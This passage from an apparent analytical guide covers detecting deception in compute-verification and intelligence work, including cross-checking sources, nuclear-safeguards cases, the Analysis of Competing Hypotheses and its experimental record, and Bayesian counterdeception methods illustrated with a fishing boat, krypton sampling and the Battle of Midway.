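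He also has to distinguish capacity from use. A substation limits how much power a site can draw, and therefore how many chips can run there, but half of its capacity may be idle. Chips also differ in how much power they need, and an outsider may not know which model a company has installed. Such a comparison can reveal a fivefold discrepancy, but probably not one of 15%.

Inspectors with access to a data centre could make a much finer comparison. Baker and colleagues propose checking whether an operator's declared work adds up to the total estimated from power meters and other sensors. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. For example, 20,000 chips can supply about 175 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors verify jobs that used 160 million, about 15 million remain unexplained. That is about half of the 31 million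 H100-hours that Meta reported using to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, though a more efficient developer could do more with those 15 million. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone would be enough to distinguish kinds of work that a state was trying to disguise.

The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" are not equally independent. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, for example, rely on the same employees. A state that hired only loyal people or intimidated its staff would weaken both at once, while a secure power meter would still work.

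### When agreement is too neat

Evidence of a real programme is usually incomplete. If a programme produces each of twenty indicators 80% of the time, independently of the others, all twenty will appear together only about 1% of the time. An analyst who finds all twenty should consider whether someone faked them using the same list of indicators.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to police line-ups. In its example, a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. There is also a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up so badly that every witness has a 90% chance of choosing him, whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to 94%. With thirteen, it falls to 52%,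 because witnesses in a properly run line-up would hardly ever all agree, so a bad line-up is the more likely explanation. Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict him.

When a deceiver may control all five indicators, the likelihood ratio similarly rises to 4.8 with three indicators and then drops to 3.3 with five. If the deceiver always fakes the complete set, finding exactly four of the five gives a ratio of about 71, because the missing one rules out deception.

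The deceiver can do this calculation too. If he always leaves one indicator out, the ratio for four out of five drops to about 3.9. Masterman's committee stopped the agents' reports from resembling each other too closely because it understood the value of slightly untidy evidence. Untidiness therefore doesn't prove that evidence is honest.

Very good evidence can also be genuine. The Soviet Union's most important agents in wartime Britain were the Cambridge Five. One of them, Anthony Blunt, worked inside MI5 and delivered so much material that Moscow became suspicious. In 1943 it concluded that all five were part of a British deception. Andrew writes that Moscow did not accept their information as genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings.

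Sources that agree more closely than their known accuracy would predict may not be independent. If five outsiders estimate a site's power use from satellite images, a method typically off by 20%, and all arrive at 101 megawatts, they have probably read each other's work or the same press release. Five accurate meters, however, should give nearly identical readings.

### How cross-checks have worked elsewhere

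The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what states declare about their nuclear activities with its own inspections, open literature, satellite images and trade information. In 2004 it followed up on papers by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority that described work Egypt had not declared. Its inspectors then learned of a series of small experiments and of unreported material, including 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride. Egypt said it had understood its reporting obligations differently, and the inspectors' findings were consistent with its account of the work. The scientists had published openly, which would have been unlikely if they were part of a careful deception.

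North Korea seems to have been more deliberate. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA analysed samples of the plutonium, the waste and dust from the equipment, and their composition implied at least three operations in different years. North Korea controlled the declaration and the building, but apparently had not realised how much laboratory analysts could learn from traces of dust.

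Nuclear accounts can also fail to balance for innocent reasons, such as measurement errors, material stuck in pipes, and poor records. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977. This was only about 3% of the total, but the IAEA considers 8 kilograms enough for a bomb. Investigators later found that much of the missing plutonium had gone into waste, and they reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms.

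These cases do not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many violations the IAEA has missed. Before 1991 it regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a large weapons programme elsewhere. That failure led the agency to use outside information much more widely. It also has inspectors and laboratories, so an analyst with only public sources should expect to do worse.

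Trade data allow a simpler comparison, since one country's exports should appear as another's imports. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap between the two figures was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of Chinese tax. It was smaller when similar products were also highly taxed, which suggests that some importers were declaring highly taxed goods as related goods with lower taxes.

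Trade figures differ for many innocent reasons. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, and the two customs offices may classify it differently or disagree about its final destination. Nvidia, for example, reported that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year, but that it sent less than 2% of its goods there by value. Nvidia says the figures differ because customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices. Without that explanation, the gap might suggest smuggling on a huge scale. Some smuggling through Singapore could still take place, but this gap is poor evidence of it.

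Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and he estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, true growth of 3% would be reported as about 4%.

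Light is an imperfect measure of an economy. A country can grow through services or farming without becoming much brighter, older satellite sensors could not register further increases in very bright cities, and gas flares shine without adding much to most people's incomes. Martínez tested many such explanations and found that they did not account for the difference. But his result is an average over many countries and cannot establish that a particular government lied. The governments also had little reason to tamper with their lights in the 1990s, when hardly anyone used them to check growth figures. They have more reason now, though lighting up a whole country would be expensive.

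The trade and lights studies are persuasive because the mismatches grow where people have more to gain from lying. Freight costs would not explain this pattern in the trade data, since they do not rise with the importer's tax rate. Martínez found that the exaggeration appeared after countries became too rich for a form of foreign aid that had rewarded them for looking poor. An analyst could apply the same test to AI chips by comparing trade records for models just above and just below an export-control limit, before and after it took effect. If the records stopped matching only for the restricted chips, and only after the restriction began, ordinary differences in bookkeeping would be an unlikely explanation.

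## Weigh rival explanations: analysis of competing hypotheses and its test results

If trade records stop matching only for restricted chips, smuggling is a good explanation, but an analyst should still compare it with others. A large buyer may have moved its purchasing office abroad, or a customs office may have changed its product codes in the same month. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) turns Heuer's advice about listing alternatives into a procedure for comparing them in one table. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

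American and British intelligence agencies teach ACH. It is one of the best known of their "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures meant to stop analysts from settling on an answer too early. It is also one of the few that researchers have tested in experiments, and the results are mostly disappointing.

### Where it came from

Heuer reportedly devised ACH in 1984 for a course on deception analysis, but some accounts place it in the 1970s, and the date is hard to confirm. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Heuer says only that he developed it for analysts dealing with a set of particularly difficult problems.

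The story about the course is plausible. According to the CIA's obituary of Heuer, one of his last assignments as an officer was to research and teach counterintelligence and the deception practices of opposing services. He also worked for the CIA as a contractor from 1979 to 1995, according to a biographical note with Heuer (2010), a talk to a committee of the US National Academies. Such a course would have had an audience, since Bruce served from 1984 to 1986 in the CIA group that began the analysis directorate's first work on denial and deception.

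A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, according to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). Official reviews had partly blamed poor analysis for the surprise of 11 September 2001 and for the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons. A 2009 US government manual calls ACH highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence for this.

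### The eight steps

1. List the hypotheses. People with different backgrounds should suggest every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges them. Heuer thinks more than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments. These include the analyst's own assumptions, and anything he would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant.
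4. Refine the matrix. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and move evidence that does not help to choose between them to a separate list.
5. Read down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis at the top. Then draw a tentative conclusion.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and work out what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
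8. Name future events that would be a reason to change the conclusion.

In the first step, Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis just because nothing supports it. Such a hypothesis is only unproven, and disproving it takes positive evidence against it. Deception is his main example, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. Analysts should keep the possibility open until they have disproved it, or at least searched systematically for evidence and found none. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of the same book, Heuer says the shortlist will frequently include a deception hypothesis.

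Heuer illustrates this with India's nuclear tests of May 1998. India had hidden its preparations, and American intelligence had reported no sign that it would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would also have listed the hypothesis that India was about to test and was concealing it. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see the preparations at all. He argues this with hindsight, and even with the extra hypothesis, analysts would not have known how likely a test was. But they probably would not have treated the lack of evidence as reassurance.

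The third step shows how diagnostic each item is. Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but is little help in choosing between illnesses. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### A worked example: the silent fishing boat

Many fishing boats broadcast their position by radio, and anyone can follow them on a public map. In an invented example, one boat's signal disappears for three days near a marine reserve where fishing is illegal. An analyst considers three explanations and scores five pieces of evidence against each, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

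| Evidence | The transmitter failed | The crew switched it off to fish in the reserve | The crew switched it off to hide a good fishing spot from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal disappeared for three days | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| It also disappeared on four earlier trips, but never in port | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| A court fined the captain two years ago for fishing in the reserve | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| The boat came home with a large catch | 0 | +1 | +1 |
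| Satellite radar images, taken every six hours, show the boat 80 km from the reserve | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Sum of the negative scores** | **−1** | **−2** | **0** |

The missing signal prompted the investigation, but it fits all three explanations, so it cannot help the analyst choose between them. The analyst therefore removes it in the fourth step.

The radar images nearly rule out illegal fishing, although it has more evidence in its favour than either rival explanation. A trip to the reserve and back is 160 km, and at its top speed of 18 km an hour the boat can cover only 108 km in the six hours between images, so it could not have visited the reserve between two of them. The best remaining explanation is that the crew was hiding a fishing spot. A faulty transmitter is still possible, since a loose cable might fail only in rough water.

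In the sixth step, the analyst notices how much the ranking depends on the radar images, which show a boat's length but not its name. If they show a different boat, illegal fishing has no evidence against it and ties for first place. The analyst should check the identification first. For the eighth step, he could ask the coastguard to photograph the boat the next time its signal disappears.

### Why ACH counts only the evidence against

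Heuer's rule is that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. He reasons that analysts can easily compile a long list of consistent evidence for almost any reasonable hypothesis, while one solid contradiction may be enough to reject it. The rule is also meant to counteract the habit of looking for support for a favourite hypothesis. He calls the ranking rough and insists that the analyst make the decision, using the matrix only as an aid.

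Mandel and colleagues think this misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about science. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but intelligence questions usually concern particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single observation rarely settles them. Most evidence only makes a hypothesis more or less likely, so evidence that supports a hypothesis matters as much as evidence that contradicts it.

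They give an example in which one hypothesis has four highly consistent items and one highly inconsistent item. Its rival has one mildly consistent item, one mildly inconsistent item and three neutral items. ACH prefers the rival because its inconsistency score is −1 rather than −2. That could easily be the wrong choice. Suppose each of the four supporting items is three times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and the contradictory item is nine times as probable under the second. If the items are independent, the combined evidence favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 3⁴ / 9 = 9.

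The scores are also coarse. In another of their examples, analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more seriously against B. At −1 for each mild item, A scores −5. An analyst who readily uses −2 gives each of the three more serious items that score, so B totals −6 and the analyst prefers A. A colleague who reserves −2 for extreme cases gives them −1 each, so B totals −3 and the colleague prefers B, although the two agree about the evidence. ACH also has no step for base rates, so a far-fetched hypothesis starts with the same score as a commonplace one.

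### When a deception hypothesis belongs in the matrix

Ignoring base rates is a particular problem with deception, because a story in which the deceiver thought of everything will always do well in ACH, however unlikely it is. Suppose someone suggests that the crew fished in the reserve while a similar boat waited 80 km away to mislead the satellite. This explanation fits all five pieces of evidence, including the radar images, so it has no minuses and ties for first place.

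Analysts therefore need a way to decide whether a deception hypothesis should get a column in the ACH matrix. Many use four checklists that The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* attributes to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst. The US Army's *RT Handbook v6* lists the technique next to ACH.

| Checklist | What the analyst asks | Answers for the fishing boat |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Would the other side gain from deceiving us, can it reach our channels, and does it have the resources? | The catch was worth more than the extra fuel, and the owner has a second boat of the same length |
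| Past opposition practices | Has it deceived people before, and in this way? | The captain has broken the rules, but nobody has known him to use a stand-in |
| Manipulability of sources | Could it control or influence the source? | The owner cannot alter the images, but he can choose which boat appears in them |
| Evaluation of evidence | Is the key evidence accurate, do other sources agree, and is anything missing? | Harbour records should show where the second boat was |

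These answers justify adding the stand-in to the matrix and suggest how to test it. If the harbour's records show the second boat at its berth on all three days, the analyst can reject that version of the deception.

The checklists are less selective when the suspect is a government. IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection* treats control over the flow of information as a test of opportunity, and every state has some control. Most also have a motive and ample means. Meeting the first checklist's criteria therefore shows only that deception is possible. Past practice is more useful because it gives a rough base rate, although it leaves out deceptions that were never discovered.

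Heuer includes similar questions in the sixth step, where the analyst takes the deception planner's position and also considers the drawbacks and benefits of deceiving. He suggests noting in each row of the matrix how easily someone could conceal or fake that item. A later version for counterdeception, ACH-CD, accounts for the deceiver in the scores themselves.

Any deception hypothesis in the matrix should be as specific as the one about the second boat, which a harbour clerk can check.

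### Experiments on bias

Before anyone tested ACH, Martin Tolcott, Freeman Marvin and Paul Lehner (1989) studied the problem it was meant to solve. They asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts to predict which of three routes an enemy would take, then gave them three rounds of reports. Each round supported the two most likely routes equally, but the analysts tended to become more confident in their first choice. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight, and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception. This fits Heuer's warning that suspicion of deception can protect an existing belief.

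*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown et al., 2004) then tested whether ACH reduces this bias. The study appeared again in 2008 with Lehner, one of the original researchers, as first author. The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They considered three explanations for the 1989 explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a sailor had planted a device. Nobody has conclusively established the cause.

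All 24 participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. Twelve used an ACH matrix as they read, and the other twelve read without one and scored the evidence at the end. The first two rounds favoured the ramming and sabotage theories, but the last two were less favourable to both, and the friction theory finished ahead in the researchers' own scoring.

Both groups finished most confident in the ramming theory. On average, they gave the friction theory 32 points out of 100 with ACH and 29 without it, so ACH did little to change first impressions.

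The researchers also measured whether people who favoured a theory rated the next round of evidence as more supportive of it. Among participants who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, a large improvement, but these figures come from groups of only five and seven people. ACH made no significant difference among the experienced analysts. In an earlier experiment by Robert Folker, ACH helped analysts on one problem but not on another.

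A British experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to Britain's intelligence agencies, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias or were swayed by the order of the evidence. The experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a large benefit but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

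In the same experiment, the possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced participants' judgements of credibility more than anything else did. Analysts evidently think about deception without much prompting, but they may not suspect the right evidence, and the Cabinet Office's version of ACH gave them little help in identifying it. Participants rated the credibility of each item, but they had no guidance on how to do so, and the ratings did not affect the final scores.

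Enide Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tried ACH on a legal problem. They gave 191 law students evidence that a suspect might be guilty and let them choose further questions to investigate. Students preferred questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they had ACH training, and the two groups reached similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the trained group reported using the matrix.

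### Experiments on accuracy

An unbiased analyst can still get the answer wrong. Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy directly with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half had just been trained in ACH and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of these the man had. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

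The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. This difference could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points, so neither group did well. The ACH group was much better at recognising which characteristics were useful, but its answers were no more accurate.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same analysts.

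| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Took the tribes' shares of the population into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on particular assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(The totals vary because some analysts in the second group left too little written work to judge.)

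Ignoring population shares probably made answers less accurate. An analyst who used all 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the size of the tribes would have ranked the Acanda first, at 36%, and the Conda second, at 33%. The Acanda make up only 5% of the population, and their true probability was 8%. ACH did not create this error, since about half of the other group made it too, but it seems to make the error more common because it has no step for considering base rates.

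Most of the trained analysts did not follow ACH fully. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each tribe, and 19 added up evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tests ACH as analysts use it shortly after a half-day course. It cannot show how well an expert who followed every step would do, though the tribe problem suggests that such an expert would still miss the base rates.

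In one of two later experiments on how people weigh evidence, 161 staff and students at a British university received the same evidence in one of three layouts. Most of those who saw ACH's matrix, and most who saw plain text, chose the answer with more evidence in its favour, even though it also had more against it. Most of those who saw the matrix turned on its side, with the hypotheses in rows, did not. ACH's prescribed layout may therefore encourage people to focus on supporting evidence and neglect contrary evidence, which the method is meant to prevent.

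The other experiment involved 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets who had not been trained in ACH. Two thirds of them weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer, compared with a third of the nine who counted only contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but insensitivity to credibility would be a serious fault in a method for detecting deception.

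Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a step-by-step method based on Bayes' rule. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with overlapping evidence, so putting dependent indicators in a table may not solve the problem of their dependence.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

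In the tribe experiment, applying simple arithmetic to the analysts' finished estimates improved accuracy much more than ACH did. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it.

Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that added up to 100%. If an analyst gave the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the correction would take 5 points from each and leave 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each answer by the total is even simpler and would have reduced the error to 13 points.

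They then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Most of the benefit came from averaging the first three analysts' answers.

Part of this improvement comes from averaging itself, which pulls extreme answers towards the middle. The researchers found that it reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by about 13.5 points, less than the analysts were individually. But the average of all 50 analysts was more accurate than that guess, and larger groups were better at ranking the tribes correctly, which averaging random numbers cannot achieve.

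Some evidence also comes from real intelligence work. American agencies have run a classified prediction market, in which analysts bet on future events and see the combined forecast. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) found that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had produced on the same questions in the usual way. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the underconfidence in the Canadian forecasts they studied by making the probabilities more extreme.

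A small open-source team can copy the simplest part of this. Three people read the same evidence, write down their probabilities without discussing them, correct any set that does not add up to 100%, and take the average. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person but not errors they share, so if a deceiver has fooled all three, the average will also be wrong. It would help if one of them worked from different sources.

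### The case for keeping parts of ACH

Supporters of ACH can fairly object that real intelligence problems are very different from the tribe problem, which came with a complete list of hypotheses and exact figures for the evidence. The experiment named all four tribes, and every untrained analyst considered all four, so it could not show whether the first step of ACH produces a fuller list.

Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH fails on an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to succeed on a harder one. This argument is convincing for the scoring rule, which will not improve when the evidence becomes vaguer, but less so for the search for hypotheses, because the hypotheses were already given in the easy problem.

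ACH also leaves a record of each analyst's reasoning. If two analysts disagree about the fishing boat, the matrix may show that they differ only over whether the radar images show the right vessel, which they can then check. But the record is less reliable than Heuer hoped. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a colleague checking it would have misunderstood their reasoning. In such cases, Heuer advises working out which consideration is missing from the matrix and adding it.

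ACH may also help people work in groups, but there is little evidence that it does. Gregorio Convertino and colleagues (2008) had nine groups of three students use a collaborative version of ACH. Bias persisted in every group and was stronger when members had started with similar beliefs. The study had no comparison group working without ACH, but the result supports Heuer's advice to bring together people who disagree.

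Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American agencies do not systematically evaluate whether these techniques work. They suggested experiments under conditions close to those in the agencies. Until someone runs them, it makes sense to keep the parts of ACH that existing experiments have not discredited: the list of hypotheses, the search for missing evidence, the check on which items matter most, and the list of events that would change the conclusion. The analyst can estimate each hypothesis's probability directly, starting from a base rate, instead of summing the minuses. Language models can now fill in a large matrix within minutes, but this does not fix the faults in the scoring rule.

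### How a deceiver could beat it

None of these experiments tested ACH against an active deceiver, someone who chose false evidence to defeat it. The instructions for the tribe problem ruled out deception by specifying that the captured man had taken a "truth serum" and that his answers were accurate. Most of the evidence about the USS Iowa was reliable. The Iraqi scenario raised the possibility of dishonesty, but nobody adjusted the evidence in response to the participants' reasoning.

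A deceiver would probably find the scoring rule useful. Because ACH rejects hypotheses on contrary evidence, he can plant one strong contradiction of the true explanation without building support for a false one. The owner of the fishing boat could do that by sending his second boat to wait in view of the satellite. That one false item would then outweigh the captain's record, the large catch and the earlier gaps in the signal.

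An analyst can limit the damage by filling in the matrix twice, once with all the evidence and once without anything the suspect could have faked. For the boat, the second version leaves out the radar images, and illegal fishing is again tied for first place. This shows that the case for the owner's innocence depends on a single item he could have arranged, though not that he did so. The next step is to ask the harbour about the second boat.

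## Add the deceiver to the calculation: likelihoods, Bayesian networks and adaptive opponents

An analyst who leaves out every item that a suspect could have faked, as in the second matrix for the fishing boat, may well discard genuine evidence. He can keep such items if he estimates how likely someone was to fake them. In 2004 Stech and Elsässer, two researchers at MITRE, built this estimate into ACH-CD, a version of ACH for counterdeception. They argued that plain ACH can make an analyst easier to deceive because it does not prompt him to ask how likely the evidence would be if his hypothesis were false. A deceiver can then plant evidence that often accompanies an activity but also occurs without it.

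This criticism is slightly unfair to Heuer, whose matrix compares each item with every hypothesis. If the analyst has listed the innocent explanation, he should notice that the evidence fits it too. But people easily confuse the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, expect this mistake mainly with evidence that looks like a cause, such as an adversary's state of mind. For example, an analyst who knows that a government fears falling behind in AI may ask how likely such a government is to start a secret programme. He should also ask how many governments have the same fear but no secret programme.

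### The krypton example

Stech and Elsässer imagine that someone detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. They describe krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so an analyst might conclude that the country is enriching uranium and probably wants nuclear weapons. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and an oil-producing country has many pipelines.

They give no exact figures, so suppose the analyst starts with a 10% probability of enrichment, and that krypton would turn up 90% of the time with enrichment and 50% without it.

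P(enrichment | krypton) = 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 0.17

Finding krypton raises the probability of enrichment only from 10% to 17%. If krypton turned up 1% of the time without enrichment, finding it would raise the probability to 91%.

The country might also release krypton on purpose, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours. Suppose it has no pipelines, so krypton would turn up by accident only 1% of the time, but a country without a programme has a 10% chance of bluffing this way. The probability of finding krypton without enrichment is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%, and finding it raises the probability of enrichment to 48% instead of 91%.

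The physics in the example is wrong. Monitors look for krypton-85, which forms when uranium atoms split in a reactor and stays in the used fuel until a reprocessing plant cuts up and dissolves the fuel to extract plutonium. Enrichment normally starts with uranium that has never been in a reactor, so it releases practically no krypton-85. The reasoning about probabilities still holds, and the corrected evidence might be a better sign of a weapons programme. Schoeppner (2018) notes that no civilian use of reprocessing currently makes economic sense, so a new plant could indicate an interest in weapons.

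Analysts can take the likelihoods for krypton-85 from field measurements. Scientists took weekly air samples around a reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, between 1985 and 1988. At 39 kilometres, they could detect the separation of 4 kilograms of plutonium a week about 40% of the time, with false alarms less than 3.5% of the time. If analysts initially put the probability of reprocessing at 10%, a detection there would raise it to at least 56%, while finding nothing would lower it only to about 6%. Detection is harder today because declared plants have released so much of the gas. According to *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing*, monitors have a realistic chance of detecting a plant only if it separates at least one bomb's worth of plutonium a week.

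### How ACH-CD works

The analyst first lists the hypotheses, including some in which the opponent hides or fakes something. For battlefield problems, Stech and Elsässer wrote software that generates the hypotheses by working out which sequences of actions would achieve the opponent's goal. For a broader question, such as whether Iran has a nuclear weapons programme, analysts supply the hypotheses and the software adds "Other" to complete the list.

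For each item of evidence, the analyst then estimates how likely the item is if each hypothesis is true and how likely it is if that hypothesis is false. This step takes the most time. Ten items and four hypotheses require 80 estimates, though many of them will be 50-50.

The software combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each hypothesis to the events it would cause, and from each event to the evidence someone might see. Every arrow has probabilities attached. Because the network separates events from evidence, it can represent concealment, where an event happens and nobody sees it, and fakery, where evidence appears without the event.

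Finally, the software ranks possible observations by the logarithm of their likelihood ratios. The logarithm is zero for a useless observation, positive for one that supports the hypothesis and negative for one that counts against it. The table applies this method to the AI cluster disguised as an aluminium smelter, using invented probabilities.

| Possible observation | Probability if it is a cluster | Probability if it is a smelter | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm (base 10) | What the cluster's owner should do |
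|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips arrive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 2.0 | Hide it |
| Chillers stand beside the halls | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.9 | Hide it |
| A 100-megawatt power line serves the site | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Alumina arrives every week | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −1.7 | Fake it |

The analyst should concentrate on what the owner needs to hide or fake, and stop buying pictures of the power line. The ranking also covers missing evidence. With these figures, the absence of alumina favours a cluster by a factor of 49.

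Stech and Elsässer point out that someone planning a deception can use the same ranking. The figures in the table are for a cluster owner who has hardly thought about alumina. If there is a 50% chance that the owner would have alumina delivered for show, the likelihood ratio for weekly deliveries rises from about 1/50 to about 1/2, and the deliveries become weak evidence that the site is a smelter.

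### One bad source or a coordinated plan

A false report may come from one bad source or from a plan that affects many sources. Stech and Elsässer call the first local deception and the second global deception, and they count honest failures such as a broken sensor as local. For example, an informant may invent a story to get more money (local), or he may be a double agent whose superiors wrote it for him (global). An analyst cannot tell which it is from one report, but can from a pattern across sources.

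Suppose three sources cover a site, and each independently falls silent one month in ten for ordinary reasons. There is also a 2% chance that the state has a plan that silences all three. If the analyst finds one source silent and has not yet checked the others, the probability of a plan is about 17%. If all three are silent, it is about 95%.

This works only if the analyst knows how often each source normally fails. Stech and Elsässer rely on analysts' experience for this, but an open-source analyst can often count the gaps in past records. He must also consider innocent events, such as a public holiday or a flood, that could silence all three sources at once. A careful deceiver could interrupt one source at a time to make his plan look like a series of accidents.

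### Reconstructing Japan's mistake at Midway

In June 1942 the Japanese navy set out to capture Midway, an American island base in the Pacific, and destroy the US Pacific Fleet. American codebreakers and analysts had worked out about 90% of the plan. False radio traffic persuaded the Japanese that the American aircraft carriers were still in the southwest Pacific. The American carriers were waiting near Midway, where they sank four Japanese carriers.

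Stech and Elsässer used this battle to show how ACH-CD might have helped a Japanese analyst. The Japanese had considered an ambush, but they never weighed it and the other possibilities against all the evidence at once. In a war game in early May, someone raised the possibility that American carriers would appear on the Japanese flank, but the umpire's ruling stopped the planners from preparing properly for it.

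The reconstruction starts with a simple count of 18 items of evidence. (The totals leave out items marked as uncertain.)

| What the Americans would do | Plain ACH: items for and against | ACH-CD: items for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Be surprised, then send their carriers | 9 for, 9 against | 8 for, 9 against |
| Be surprised and not respond | 7 for, 6 against | 9 for, 8 against |
| Wait in ambush | 10 for, 7 against | 9 for, 7 against |

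The two methods give similar results, and plain ACH already has the most items in favour of an ambush, so this example does little to support the claim that plain ACH makes analysts easier to deceive. One of the 18 items is a scout's sighting of the American carriers on 4 June, after the battle had begun. Without it, the ACH-CD count slightly favours no response (9 for, 7 against) over an ambush (8 for, 7 against).

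The Bayesian network changes the estimate much more. Stech and Elsässer started with a 70% probability that the Americans would be surprised and send their carriers, 20% that they would be surprised and not respond, 9% for an ambush and 1% for anything else. Signs of hiding and faking alone raised the probability of an ambush to more than 85%. With all the evidence, that probability was 70% by the end of May and 98% by 3 June.

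Some of these signs suggest that the Americans expected an attack. They destroyed every long-range reconnaissance flight Japan sent to Midway, and they extended their own searches from 500 to 700 miles. Japanese scouts saw no American carriers in the South Pacific after 17 May, although the radio traffic there continued. But the Japanese would also have heard radio traffic if the carriers had really been there. Stech and Elsässer list the traffic as a possible sign of three of Whaley's methods (repackaging, mimicking and inventing), which makes it easy to count the same fact three times.

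The 98% also depends on probabilities chosen after the outcome was known. Moving from 9% to 98% requires evidence about 500 times as likely with an ambush as without one. If the evidence were only 50 times as likely, the result would be 83%. If the analyst had also started at 1% instead of 9%, the result would be about a third. Even that probability would have given Japan good reason to send out more scouts before risking its carriers.

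Stech and Elsässer suggest that a Japanese feint towards Australia or New Guinea in late May might have exposed the false radio traffic, because the American carriers would not have appeared. The Americans had run a similar test. They told Midway to report by uncoded radio that it was short of water. Japanese listeners then reported that "AF" was short of water, which confirmed that AF was the Japanese code name for Midway.

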